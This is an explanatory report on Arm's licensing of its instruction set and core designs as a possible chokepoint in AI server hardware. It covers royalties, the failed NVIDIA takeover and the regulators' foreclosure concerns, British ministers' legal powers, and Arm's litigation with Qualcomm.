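# Arm's instruction-set licensing as a chokepoint in AI hardware

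## What Arm licenses and how AI computers came to use it

Arm Holdings, a company in Cambridge, England, designs computer processors and licenses the designs to other firms. Its customers, including NVIDIA, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Samsung, build Arm's technology into their own chips and pay Arm for each chip they ship. They have shipped more than 350 billion, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2026, and over 99% of the smartphones sold in that year contained Arm technology. Servers adopted it much later, and in 2018 nearly every server in a commercial data centre still had an Intel or AMD processor. Arm technology is now in a large share of new AI servers, which may give one company, controlled by the Japanese group SoftBank since 2016, power over them.

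A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that few firms control and others cannot soon replace, and to which the firms in control are free to deny access. Even a sole supplier may have no lawful way to stop supplying if it has signed a perpetual contract, however badly its customer needs the goods.

Only Arm licenses the Arm instruction set, but Intel and AMD processors use x86, and anyone may implement RISC-V without a licence fee. The strength of Arm's position therefore depends on how long a customer would need to switch to another instruction set, and on what Arm's contracts let it withhold in the meantime.

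### Instruction sets and software lock-in

An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the set of commands that a processor can carry out, together with the pattern of bits that stands for each one. Each command does something small, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program if a result is zero. Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into a file of instructions for one particular ISA. In 64-bit Arm code every instruction is four bytes long, while an x86 instruction can be one to fifteen bytes long. A processor built for one ISA cannot directly run a file compiled for the other. Arm's *Form 20-F*, its filing with the US securities regulator for the year to March 2025, describes the architecture as "essentially a common language for software developers".

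The instruction set architecture (ISA) defines what each instruction does, but not how the circuits carry it out. Those circuits make up a processor's core, and one server chip may hold over a hundred cores. Two companies can design quite different cores that run the same programs. Arm licenses both the ISA and its own core designs, and most of what follows depends on which of the two a customer has licensed.

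If a program's code is ordinary and its owner has the source, moving it to another ISA sometimes takes only recompiling and testing. But some programs contain instructions written by hand for speed, and some rely on a library that its vendor supplies only for x86. Parallel programs may also depend, without their programmers knowing it, on x86's strict rules about the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to other cores. Arm's rules are looser, so a bug that never appeared on x86 can appear after the move. Translation software can run the old file on the new chip, but usually more slowly.

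Moving software to Arm can be a large job. Arm (2025) reported in November that Google had moved more than 30,000 of its more than 100,000 applications and meant to move most of them. Google had covered less than a third of the total, even though it owns its programs' source code and has thousands of engineers to work on them. A firm that runs other companies' commercial software has to wait for each vendor to move it.

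Google is not necessarily locked into Arm. A company that runs both Arm and x86 servers has to maintain its software for both, and while it does, it can go back to x86 whenever it likes. It becomes locked in when it stops maintaining the x86 version. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, gave a reason to do so on the company's July 2025 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *Arm Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. He argued that a data centre is simpler to manage with a single software stack on a single CPU architecture, and he expected this to help raise Arm's share of the largest clouds above half.

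### From phones to servers

Acorn Computers, Apple and the chip firm VLSI Technology set up Arm as a joint venture in 1990 because they wanted a processor that was fast, easy to program and power-efficient. One of the first products to use it was a battery-powered forerunner of the tablet. In the mid-1990s Arm's designs took hold in mobile phones, also because they used little power. The many chip makers entering that market each needed a small, efficient processor, and Arm could license one design to all of them and charge each a fraction of what the design would have cost to develop. Software strengthened Arm's position, and all the main phone operating systems now depend on its processors. Arm told investors that its share of the market for smartphones' main chips had stayed above 99% for many years.

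In servers, the same effect worked against Arm for a long time because the software was written for x86. Arm observes that a new architecture has trouble displacing an incumbent with an established ecosystem. Then a handful of cloud companies grew so large that designing their own server processors could make financial sense. Arm licensed other firms to design chips that used its architecture, while Intel and AMD sold x86 chips but did not generally license others to design them.

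In 2018 Arm launched Neoverse, a family of core designs for servers and networks, and Amazon's cloud division introduced Graviton, its first Arm server chip. Graviton used an older Arm core, but its successor, Graviton2, used Neoverse. Microsoft and Google later built their own Arm server chips, Cobalt and Axion. In 2021 NVIDIA announced Grace, a Neoverse chip intended for AI systems and supercomputers.

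### What a customer buys

The least a customer can license from Arm is the architecture, which gives it the right to design its own cores that run Arm's instruction set. The customer receives the specification and does the engineering itself. Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA design cores under this type of licence. The customer pays a licence fee and then a royalty on each chip shipped. Arm does not publish the rates, but it says the royalty typically rises as a chip includes more Arm products, so an architecture licensee should pay less than a customer that also licenses a core designed by Arm. Arm lists as a business risk that customers may choose architecture licences over its own processor designs.

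An architecture licensee still needs Arm for some things after the first delivery. It has to show, with Arm's compliance tests, that its cores carry out instructions as the specification requires, since software for Arm might otherwise fail on them. It also needs new versions of the instruction set, which add instructions for tasks such as AI arithmetic. A customer without the new version could still build chips that run existing software, but it would fall behind as programmers began to use the new instructions. Whether it could lawfully keep building those chips depends on its contract, because Arm's licences run "for a finite or perpetual term", according to its July 2026 letter to shareholders (Arm, 2026). Arm's long dispute with Qualcomm is about architecture licences.

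Most customers take an implementation licence, which lets them build chips with finished cores designed by Arm. They add memory controllers, connections and whatever else the chip needs. Some license a particular design, while others subscribe to a catalogue under schemes called Total Access and Flexible Access. At the end of March 2026, Arm counted 56 Total Access licences and 329 Flexible Access licences. Each of these customers also pays royalties on substantially all the chips it ships.

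In return the customer gets technical support, patches and bug fixes for an agreed period. It depends on Arm more than an architecture licensee does, because its next chip will normally use Arm's next core. Arm estimates that designing a new processor can take two to three years, and designing the chip around it another two to three. A customer that lost access to future cores and decided to design its own would therefore need about four to six years if it did the two jobs in sequence. It would also need an architecture licence or a different instruction set before it started. Buying finished x86 chips would be far quicker, but the customer would have to give up its own chip and have its software ready to run on x86.

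Arm's third offer is the compute subsystem (CSS), a larger block in which Arm has already assembled and checked the cores, the links between them and other parts. The customer needs less time and fewer engineers but pays a higher royalty. By July 2025, Arm had signed 16 CSS licences with ten companies, more than double the number a year earlier, and five of the ten were already shipping chips (Arm, 2025). Microsoft's Cobalt 200 server chip is built on a CSS. A CSS customer needs the same patches, support and successor designs from Arm as any implementation licensee, but for a larger part of the chip. It has probably also kept fewer engineers who could take over that part.

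If a company sells $1 billion worth of server chips, a 5% royalty on their price yields Arm $50 million, and a 10% royalty yields $100 million. These rates are illustrative, since Arm discloses none for servers and some contracts set a fixed fee per chip instead, but they are close to the real rates for premium phones. In the July 2025 call transcribed by Statementdog, Arm's chief financial officer, Jason Child, put those at 2.5% to 3% of the chip's price for version 8 of the architecture, roughly 5% for version 9, roughly 10% for a CSS, and more than that in the newest CSS contracts. On $1 billion of phone chips, Arm's royalties have therefore risen from at most $30 million to over $100 million as customers moved from version 8 to the newest CSS contracts.

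Child added that Arm had once thought 10% was getting close to a ceiling. Customers went on to pay more than that, and they would have been less willing to do so if they could easily leave. But they were also getting more for their money, because a CSS replaces work they would otherwise do themselves.

Even so, Arm's revenue is small compared with spending on the hardware that depends on it. Arm took in $4.92 billion from all markets, including phones, in the year to March 2026. According to Arm, the market-research firm IDC now expects worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to reach almost $500 billion in 2026. A higher royalty would annoy buyers of AI servers but would hardly stop them from buying. If Arm can do serious harm, it would be by withholding permission or designs.

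### Arm's place in an AI server

Accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs, do most of the calculation in an AI server, but they need a general-purpose processor to run the rest of it. This processor, the host CPU, runs the operating system, fetches data from storage and prepares it, gives the accelerator its work and handles much of the traffic to other machines. CPUs also run the ordinary programs that an AI agent calls on, such as a database search or a test of newly written code. Supplying CPUs for agents has become a market in its own right. Arm told shareholders that Amazon has a multi-year agreement to supply Meta with tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for this purpose.

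The Arm chip in an AI computer is usually the host processor. Accelerators have their own instruction sets, and a model's heavy arithmetic does not run as Arm code, so most of the mathematical software does not have to change when the host does. The software around it has to be ported, from the operating system and drivers to the programs that prepare data. That is a smaller job than porting Google's 100,000 applications, at least for a company whose servers only train and run models.

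Most servers with NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, had x86 hosts. The H100 belongs to a generation of GPUs called Hopper, which was followed by Blackwell. In Statementdog's transcript, Haas said Arm went from "essentially zero share with Hopper to almost exclusive share with Blackwell". He is right that Arm's share rose, but he slightly overstates both ends of the change. NVIDIA did sell a Hopper product with an Arm-based Grace host, and it also sells Blackwell GPUs in systems with Intel processors, such as its own DGX B200. The Intel systems also show that a Blackwell GPU can work without Arm.

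A buyer cannot easily swap the host processor in a Grace Blackwell system, because NVIDIA puts one Arm-based Grace chip and two Blackwell GPUs on a single module and joins them with its own high-speed link. Companies ordering H100 servers could choose between Intel and AMD for the host, but a company that wants to avoid the Arm processor in Grace Blackwell has to order a different system.

Arm has credited Grace Blackwell with up to 25 times the energy efficiency of x86-based H100 systems, "uniquely enabled by Arm". The comparison does not support this claim, because the GPUs, which do most of the computing, and the links among them also changed. A fair test of the host CPU would pair the same GPUs with an Arm CPU and then an x86 CPU.

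Grace contains 72 of Arm's Neoverse cores, so NVIDIA depended on Arm for that chip's core design as well as its instruction set. For Grace's successor, Vera, which had gone into full production by July 2026, NVIDIA designed its own cores, called Olympus. They still run Arm's instruction set, and an architecture licence permits NVIDIA to design such cores. Arm calls Vera "built on Arm", a description that is true of both chips but doesn't distinguish Arm's cores from NVIDIA's. NVIDIA no longer has to wait for the next Neoverse core, and it has a team that can design a server core. It still needs the licence and, over time, new versions of the instruction set, and its software is still Arm software.

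Google's latest TPU systems use its Axion chip as the host. Google designs the accelerator and the rest of the Axion chip, but Axion's Neoverse cores come from Arm.

### How far adoption has gone

Most of the available figures come from Arm or reach the public through it, and they measure different things. Arm reported in July 2026 that customers had shipped more than 1.5 billion Neoverse cores. The first billion took six years and the latest 500 million took nine months, about four times the earlier average rate. Part of the increase comes from chips having more cores. Graviton2 had 64 cores and Graviton5 has 192, so core shipments can triple without any increase in chip shipments. The total also includes cores in networking equipment, and it presumably excludes Vera, whose cores NVIDIA designed.

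Arm claims about half of the market among the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers. After launching its own server chip in March 2026, it put its share at "about 50%" of their CPU compute. In June, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud as x86 grip slips* (Wang, 2026) reported that Arm said it had passed 50%. The latest figures are in *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Arm's November results. It gives Arm's share of servers at the top hyperscalers as 15% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025, with a forecast of more than 60% by the end of 2026.

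These numbers need care because the unit has varied between Neoverse chips, CPU compute and Arm servers. A year earlier, Haas had put the 2024 share at about 18%. Arm's 2025 figure was for chips "shipped to top hyperscalers", so it measures new purchases. Servers last for years, so the share of machines actually running must be lower. Amazon's statement that Graviton supplied most of the compute capacity it added in 2025 also covers only new capacity. It is good evidence of what Amazon now prefers to install, but Amazon still has a large x86 fleet.

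The figure most relevant to AI is an IDC finding, cited by Arm, that spending on Arm-based accelerated servers, those with GPUs or similar chips, nearly doubled in two quarters and has passed spending on x86 ones. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, also attributes the shift to GPU clusters and other expensive AI systems. These figures count the price of the whole server, most of which goes to accelerators. When a cloud company buys a Grace Blackwell rack, for example, the GPUs are counted as part of Arm server spending. The IDC figure is therefore a poor guide to what Arm earns, though it gives a fair idea of how much AI hardware now uses an Arm host processor.

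## Britain's claim on Arm and NVIDIA's failed purchase

SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 with the British government's support, after promising to create jobs. Four years later it agreed to sell Arm to NVIDIA, and many of the companies that depended on Arm's licences objected because NVIDIA competed with them. Regulators had to work out in detail how Arm's owner could use those licences against other chip makers. The dispute also showed how much control Britain has over a company it regards as important to national security.

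### SoftBank's undertakings

SoftBank announced its offer for Arm on 18 July 2016, less than a month after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The price was £17 a share, or £24.4 billion in all, 43% above the last closing price (Arm, 2016).

SoftBank backed its offer with post-offer undertakings, which are voluntary under Britain's takeover code but binding once given (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). According to Conventus Law (2016), SoftBank's were the first on any British bid, and they were unconditional. SoftBank had to at least double Arm's British workforce within five years, employ more people abroad, and keep the headquarters in Cambridge for the same period. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* put the British target at 3,498 employees by autumn 2021. SoftBank also promised to maintain the proportion of technical staff, so that it could not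 meet the target with cheap hires.

The takeover took effect in September 2016, so the undertakings lapsed in September 2021. In March 2022 Arm said it would cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. The undertakings had never restricted who could license Arm's technology or who could buy Arm from SoftBank.

### The NVIDIA bid

On 13 September 2020, SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to NVIDIA for $40 billion. NVIDIA would pay $21.5 billion in its own shares and $12 billion in cash, including $2 billion at signing (King, 2020, *Nvidia is buying SoftBank’s Arm chip division in biggest semiconductor deal ever*). SoftBank could earn another $5 billion if Arm performed well, and Arm's employees would get $1.5 billion in NVIDIA shares. Arm said in its announcement that NVIDIA would continue open licensing and "customer neutrality".

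Customers had reason to doubt that Arm would stay neutral under NVIDIA. Under SoftBank, Arm did not sell chips that competed with its licensees' products, so it generally gained when any of them sold more. NVIDIA competed with some licensees in network processors and chips for cars, and it was developing Grace, a data-center processor. Microsoft, Google and Qualcomm reportedly complained about the deal (Vanian, 2021, *Federal Trade Commission sues Nvidia to block its $40 billion Arm acquisition*).

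*Anticipated Acquisition by NVIDIA Corporation of Arm Limited* (2021), Nvidia and Arm's submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), listed the licensees MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell as supporters of the deal. The two companies argued that Qualcomm had a selfish reason to object, because it was going to design its own cores and would benefit if the Arm cores that MediaTek used fell behind. That may be true of Qualcomm, but it is a poor explanation for the objections from Google and Microsoft, since neither was selling chips with cores of its own design.

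On 19 April 2021 Oliver Dowden, the minister for digital affairs, intervened in NVIDIA's proposed purchase of Arm on national security grounds. After such an intervention, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports on competition, and the minister then decides whether the deal needs an in-depth investigation, according to the CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*. The CMA delivered its report on 20 July and recommended an in-depth investigation. In August, Fortune (2021) carried a Bloomberg report that the government was considering blocking the deal.

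The European Commission opened its own in-depth inquiry in October (Smith, 2021, *United States FTC Files Lawsuit to Block NVIDIA-Arm Acquisition*). On 16 November Dowden's successor, Nadine Dorries, ordered an in-depth British inquiry into both competition and security. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted on 2 December to sue, and it set a trial for August 2022.

NVIDIA and SoftBank abandoned the sale of Arm in February 2022. SoftBank kept $1.25 billion that NVIDIA had paid in advance, and NVIDIA kept a 20-year Arm licence, which should last until about 2040. The licence gave NVIDIA secure access to Arm's technology for longer than many of its rivals had. Several licensees had told the CMA that at least some of their licences would expire, and they feared that an Arm owned by NVIDIA would not renew them.

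### How NVIDIA could have used Arm against its rivals

In competition law, foreclosure means that a supplier harms its customers' ability to compete by refusing to supply them or by degrading what it supplies. The CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021), its July report to the minister, is the fullest published analysis of whether NVIDIA could have done this with Arm's technology and whether it would have profited from doing so.

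The CMA accepted that existing contracts might protect licensees in the short term, for products those contracts already covered. But NVIDIA could refuse to renew a licence or to license a new entrant. It could also reserve new designs and features for itself, and even a perpetual licence would not necessarily entitle its holder to them. One architecture licensee said Arm had no obligation to provide versions of the instruction set released after the licence expired. Another licensee said Arm had stopped offering perpetual licences in 2020, and Arm confirmed that it preferred fixed-term or single-use licences.

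NVIDIA could also harm its rivals without refusing them licences. It could raise their royalties when contracts were renegotiated, release new cores to them late, or give them worse technical support. Some of Arm's support was discretionary, so a licensee might have no contractual right to the help it was used to. Nor could a contract specify which problems Arm's engineers would work on five years later.

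NVIDIA and Arm replied that Arm could not single out NVIDIA's rivals, because its cores were general-purpose and it didn't know what customers used them for. This was unconvincing because many licensees told the CMA that they gave Arm details of their intended products, development plans and sales. Arm had also designed Neoverse specifically for cloud computing, so delaying it would hurt makers of server chips but not phone makers.

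Regulators also worried that licensees might stop telling Arm what they needed, for fear that NVIDIA would learn their plans and bring out a similar product first. According to Rappler, the FTC said hundreds of chip companies would hesitate to keep working closely with Arm. Arm's designs could then become less useful to them, even if NVIDIA never misused their information.

Whether foreclosure would be profitable depends on how much more NVIDIA earned from a chip than Arm earned from a royalty. Suppose a rival's server chip sells for $1,000 and Arm receives a $50 royalty from that sale, while NVIDIA makes $400 profit on a comparable chip. If NVIDIA owned Arm and refused the licence, it would lose $50 for every chip the rival no longer sold and gain $400 each time one of those buyers chose NVIDIA instead. It would profit overall if it won more than one in eight of the lost sales. These numbers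 are invented because the CMA withheld the real ones as confidential, but it concluded that profits on finished chips were much greater than the royalties at stake.

The argument was strong for SmartNICs, network cards with their own processors that take over some of a server's data handling. Nearly all of them, including Intel's, used Arm. NVIDIA's share of sales by value had risen from below 5% in 2018 to between 10% and 20% in 2020, so it could expect to pick up customers from a weakened rival. In reply to the FTC's suit, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021) gave one good counterexample, that NVIDIA's own BlueField card already used RISC-V for one of its core processors.

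The argument was weaker for server CPUs. In 2020 Arm's share of the server CPU market was below 5%, and NVIDIA had not yet begun to sell Grace. A cloud company that lost access to Neoverse could have bought more x86 chips, which it already knew how to run, and NVIDIA would have lost the royalty and gained nothing. The CMA responded that customers increasingly wanted an alternative to x86. That is plausible, but NVIDIA's customers gave the CMA mixed answers about whether Grace would be a substitute for other Arm-based CPUs.

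The CMA also feared that NVIDIA would make Arm CPUs work better with its own GPUs than with anyone else's. NVIDIA already had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. The companies replied that NVIDIA was developing its own CPU anyway and could combine that CPU with its GPUs without owning Arm. NVIDIA later did so as a licensee, with its Grace CPU. But owning Arm would also have let NVIDIA make rival combinations work less well by changing the instruction set or Arm's designs.

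Outside the data centre, the CMA expected harm in chips for cars, games consoles and the more powerful connected devices. The FTC's complaint was narrower, covering driver-assistance chips for cars, SmartNICs and Arm-based CPUs for cloud providers.

### NVIDIA's reply and why regulators rejected it

NVIDIA argued that licensing Arm widely was in its own interest. It made most of its money from GPUs, and a GPU needs a CPU beside it. If more companies made good Arm CPUs, server makers would have more choice and CPU prices would fall, which would help NVIDIA sell GPUs. Refusing licences would cost it royalties and discourage programmers from writing software for Arm.

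NVIDIA did have an incentive to support Arm in general, but it could still have gained by doing so while holding back its closest competitors. The CMA thought this would do limited damage to Arm's software base, since licensees had already invested heavily in it and had few alternatives. The CMA also gave little weight to NVIDIA's statements about open licensing, because NVIDIA had made them either after the deal became public or to its own board when it probably expected a regulatory review.

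NVIDIA's other main argument was that Arm needed its money. NVIDIA and Arm said that Intel and AMD could spend far more on research, and that an independent Arm could not earn enough to compete with them in servers. SoftBank had considered and rejected a stock-market listing for Arm twice, in 2019 and early 2020. Simon Segars, then Arm's chief executive, said that pressure for short-term profit would "suffocate our ability to invest". NVIDIA expected a listed Arm to neglect servers and concentrate on phones and small connected devices.

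This prediction turned out to be wrong. Arm listed in 2023, and by its own estimate close to half of the computing power shipped to the largest cloud companies in 2025 was Arm-based, mostly in chips its licensees designed. The CMA had judged Arm's prospects more accurately. In 2021 it cited SoftBank's forecast that Arm would exceed 25% of the data-centre market in 2028, and it doubted that a company worth $40 billion could not grow. However, much of the demand came from NVIDIA's own Grace processor and from an AI boom that neither side could have fully foreseen.

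NVIDIA also offered legally binding commitments. For five years it would keep Arm's licensing open, give all licensees equal and early access to new technology, and protect their confidential information. An independent trustee would monitor it. The CMA thought five years was far too short for an industry with long development cycles, and it doubted that anyone could enforce the commitments even over a longer period:

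- Licensees could not see one another's contracts, so they could not tell whether the terms they were offered were fair.
- Engineers who had worked on a rival's product could move to another part of NVIDIA and take what they knew with them.
- NVIDIA could steer Arm's research towards its own needs before there was any finished technology to share.

By December 2021, NVIDIA had expanded its offer to the FTC to include a separate Arm Licensing Company with the sole right to license Arm's CPU technology outside China. Firewalls would keep licensees' secrets from NVIDIA, and all licensees would have access to new technology at substantially the same time as NVIDIA's own design teams. NVIDIA, SoftBank and Arm complained that the FTC had sued without acknowledging this offer. The separate company would have made it harder for NVIDIA to refuse or delay a rival's licence. It would have done less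 to limit NVIDIA's influence over the direction of Arm's research, because NVIDIA would still have owned the business that designed the cores.

No court ruled on the regulators' concerns. The CMA's July report came from a first-stage investigation, which needed to find only a realistic prospect of harm, and the CMA cancelled the in-depth inquiry on 8 February 2022. The FTC dismissed its complaint after NVIDIA withdrew. The regulators had a well-supported prediction of how an owner would behave, but no example of Arm shutting out a customer's rivals. Arm now sells its own chips, and the FTC is reportedly investigating whether it restricts rivals' access to the architecture, according to Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm*.

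### What British ministers can and cannot do

The government's security case was broader than its competition case. In her decision letter, DCMS's *Proposed Acquisition of Arm Ltd by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021), Dorries wrote that Arm's ubiquity "makes the accessibility and reliability of Arm IP necessary for national security". She feared that weaker competition would make products less secure, and that Britain might become less able to develop and run its own defence systems. She also worried that foreign regulators could demand changes to how Arm's subsidiaries were governed.

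Companies and others that wrote to the CMA argued that an American owner would bring Arm under US export rules, so the US government would decide who could have its technology. One described Arm as Britain's "sole remaining bargaining chip" in a struggle for technological sovereignty. But to bargain with Arm's technology, a government needs the power to withhold it or ensure its supply. Calling Arm a strategic asset gives the government neither power, because the term has no legal force in Britain.

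The British state owns no shares in Arm. It holds golden shares, which carry a veto, in the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, but it has none in Arm. SoftBank owns the great majority of Arm and can appoint its directors. When ministers wanted Arm to list in London, they could only try to persuade SoftBank, which chose New York.

Britain's main legal power over Arm's ownership is now the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act came fully into force in January 2022, too late for the NVIDIA bid, which the government reviewed under an older law. It requires a buyer to get approval before its stake in a company in certain sensitive sectors rises above 25%, 50% or 75%. Computing hardware is one of these sectors, and the definition includes processor designs and instruction sets. A purchase made without approval is void. Ministers can also review a smaller purchase that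 gives the buyer material influence over the company.

If ministers find a risk to national security, they can block a purchase, reverse it or attach conditions without also having to show that it would harm competition. A second NVIDIA bid would therefore be legally simpler to block than the first. In July 2025 the government proposed giving semiconductors their own category under the Act, but this would change how it classifies companies like Arm more than it would change its powers over them.

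The Act can also apply to individual licences, because it covers deals that grant the right to use intellectual property. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could in principle stop an Arm licence in the same way, if they could show that it posed a security risk. They can also use export licensing to restrict what Arm sends abroad.

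These are all powers to stop a transaction. Ministers can make a buyer promise to keep research or supply in Britain as a condition of approving a takeover, but they cannot impose such conditions if nobody is buying Arm. The Act does not let them order SoftBank to keep Arm's engineers in Cambridge now that its undertakings have lapsed, or make Arm renew a British chip designer's licence.

That designer could turn to competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The CMA can order such companies to change their conduct, but British and European law requires them to license their intellectual property only in exceptional circumstances. Cases are also slow. Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding the technical information Sun's servers needed to work with Windows, and the Commission did not order Microsoft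 to provide it until 2004. A chip designer that waited that long for a licence would miss several generations of Arm's cores.

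## From licensor to chip seller, 2022–2026

When the sale of Arm to NVIDIA collapsed in February 2022, SoftBank decided to list Arm on the stock market, an option it had rejected twice before. Rene Haas replaced Simon Segars as Arm's chief executive at the same time. Arm could raise its profits by charging licensees more for each chip or by selling chips itself, and under Haas it has done both. The attempt to charge more ended in court, where Arm's largest American phone-chip customer showed how far a good contract can protect a licensee from higher charges.

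### The 2023 listing

Arm listed on Nasdaq on 14 September 2023. SoftBank sold about 10% of the company at $51 a share, which raised $4.87 billion and valued Arm at about $54.5 billion. The money went to SoftBank, so Arm got nothing extra to spend on research. The valuation was about 20 times Arm's revenue of $2.68 billion for the previous financial year, which makes sense only if profits grow a lot.

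British ministers had lobbied for a London listing, but in March 2023 Arm said it would list only in the United States that year. London's rules on dealings between a company and its controlling shareholder were reportedly one of the obstacles. Arm kept its headquarters in Cambridge.

Ten customers and suppliers, among them Apple, AMD, Google, Intel, MediaTek, NVIDIA, Samsung and the chip manufacturer TSMC, said they were interested in buying up to $735 million of the shares. The full amount would have given them about 1.3% of Arm between them, far too little to block a royalty increase. SoftBank kept about 90% and still owns the great majority.

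In 2025 Arm's owner, SoftBank, bought Ampere, which designs Arm-based server chips and sells them in competition with other licensees. SoftBank is also one of Arm's biggest customers. A licensing and design-services agreement between the two brought Arm $209 million in the quarter to September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, a summary of the results call. That was 27% of Arm's licensing revenue for the quarter. Haas became SoftBank's vice chairman on 1 December 2026 and will continue to run Arm under an agreement through 2033, according to TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*.

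### The plan to charge more

Arm began planning to raise royalties well before the listing. Documents released at the December 2024 trial between Arm and Qualcomm described a project called Picasso, dating from at least 2019. It aimed to add about $1 billion a year to Arm's smartphone revenue over roughly a decade, partly by raising the royalty by as much as 300% for customers that used Arm's ready-made cores with version 9 of the architecture.

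A 300% increase means paying four times as much. In July 2025, Arm's finance chief said phone royalties ranged from at most 3% of a chip's price on version 8 to more than 10% in the newest compute subsystem contracts. That increase is close to fourfold, though part of it pays for extra engineering.

Arm's executives discussed a weakness in the plan among themselves. Qualcomm and Apple had the engineers and the architecture licences to design their own cores, and customers that do so pay Arm the lower architecture royalty. Raising the price of Arm's cores would give such customers another reason to stop using them. Qualcomm threatened the plan directly when it bought a company that was good at designing cores.

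### Arm's case over Nuvia

Former Apple engineers founded Nuvia in 2019 to design a server processor, and the start-up held its own architecture licence from Arm. Qualcomm bought Nuvia for $1.4 billion in March 2021 and put its engineers to work on cores for laptops and phones, where Qualcomm had mostly been using Arm's designs.

Arm argued that Nuvia's licence could not pass to a new owner without Arm's consent. Nuvia had agreed to higher royalties than Qualcomm paid under its own architecture licence, so the royalties on the new cores depended on which contract covered them. Arm and Qualcomm failed to agree on new terms, and Arm terminated Nuvia's licence in early 2022. In August it sued Qualcomm and Nuvia in Delaware and asked the court to order them to destroy the designs Nuvia developed under the licence. Qualcomm replied that its own licence covered the work.

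In October 2024, two months before the trial, Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's own architecture licence. Qualcomm had just launched a phone chip with the new cores. If the cancellation had taken effect, Qualcomm would have had to stop selling chips with its own cores or risk a large claim for damages. Sixty days is too short to redesign a phone processor, and moving Android phones to another instruction set would take even longer.

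But cancelling Qualcomm's licence would have hurt Arm too. Qualcomm supplied 11% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2023, or about $295 million, according to Arm's listing prospectus. Other architecture licensees, including NVIDIA and Apple, would also have seen that Arm was willing to cancel a licence in the middle of a dispute.

The trial ended on 20 December, at about the time the notice was due to expire. The jury found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered its chips with the Nuvia-derived cores. It could not agree on whether Nuvia had breached its licence (Montgomery, 2024, *Split Del. Jury Clears Qualcomm In Arm Ltd. Chip Fight*). According to Business Reporter, this left one of the jury's three questions open, and Judge Maryellen Noreika encouraged the companies to try mediation. Arm promised to seek a new trial, but in January 2025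 it withdrew the cancellation notice and told Qualcomm that it had no current plan to end the licence.

In September 2025, Noreika entered judgment for Qualcomm and Nuvia on every claim, which settled the open question, and refused Arm a new trial. Qualcomm (2025) called the result a "complete victory". According to Paul, Weiss, which represented Qualcomm, she cited Haas's testimony that Arm had earned historic licensing and royalty revenues after it terminated Nuvia's licence. That testimony made it hard for Arm to argue that the episode had harmed it much. Arm said it would appeal.

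Qualcomm kept its chips on sale throughout the dispute, which is good evidence that Arm cannot simply stop a large architecture licensee from selling chips. The case is less reassuring for small licensees. Arm did terminate Nuvia's licence, and Nuvia's cores reached the market only because their new owner had a second licence that covered them and could pay for more than three years of litigation. An independent start-up in the same position would probably have run out of money before a court ruled, even if it had a winning case.

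The result also matters for AI servers. Qualcomm plans to sell a data-centre processor, the Dragonfly C1000, and Arm itself cited the plan to shareholders in July 2026 as a sign of the architecture's success. If Arm had won the order it asked for in 2022, Qualcomm would have had to rebuild its core designs before entering that market.

### Qualcomm's case over withheld support

In a second case, filed in Delaware in April 2024 and later expanded, Qualcomm accused Arm of keeping the licence in force while withholding what Qualcomm needed to use it. This is harder to see than cancelling a licence, which is done openly and which a court can review quickly.

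The main item was the Arm Compliance Kit, the tests that an architecture licensee's cores must pass. Qualcomm alleged that Arm had deliberately withheld the kit, along with software patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. A core designer without the current tests can run its own, but it will at least lose time, it may miss a fault that Arm's tests would have caught, and it cannot show that it has met Arm's standard. Qualcomm also complained that Arm had refused to offer it commercially reasonable terms for other licences.

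After a five-day trial, the jury found on 13 October 2026 that Arm had breached the architecture licence and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. It rejected Qualcomm's other four claims, as EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* reported, and set the damages at $2. Arm called the verdict "favorable", and Qualcomm also declared victory.

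Courts award nominal damages like these when a claimant has proved a wrong but not a loss that the jury can quantify. Perhaps the missing tests and patches did Qualcomm little harm because it had enough experienced engineers to work around them, or perhaps it lost sales to the delay but could not prove which ones. A licensee with fewer engineers would find it harder both to work around the problem and to prove its losses. Either way, $2 will not discourage Arm from doing the same to another licensee.

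The breach could cost Arm far more because of a clause in Qualcomm's licence. Qualcomm says the clause allows its royalties to be suspended for five years, and Tom's Hardware reported after the verdict that the judge could still order this. If Qualcomm's payments are still near their 2023 level of $295 million a year and are mostly royalties, a five-year suspension would cost Arm more than $1 billion. The cost could be much lower, since the clause may cover only royalties under the architecture licence and Qualcomm also licenses other Arm technology. Few other licensees are likely to have such a clause, and those without one would have to prove their losses to a jury.

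The finding about Meta suggests a different motive from the one in the Nuvia case, where Arm was mainly defending its royalties. In early 2025 Arm was reportedly competing with Qualcomm, one of its licensees, to sell Meta a server processor.

### The AGI CPU

At the December 2024 trial, Haas testified that Arm did not build chips, though he said it was always considering different strategies. In March 2026, Arm launched the AGI CPU, the first data-centre chip it had designed to sell under its own name. Despite its name, the AGI CPU is an ordinary server processor. It has up to 136 of Arm's Neoverse V3 cores and uses 300 watts. TSMC makes the chip, and Meta, the lead partner, helped develop it.

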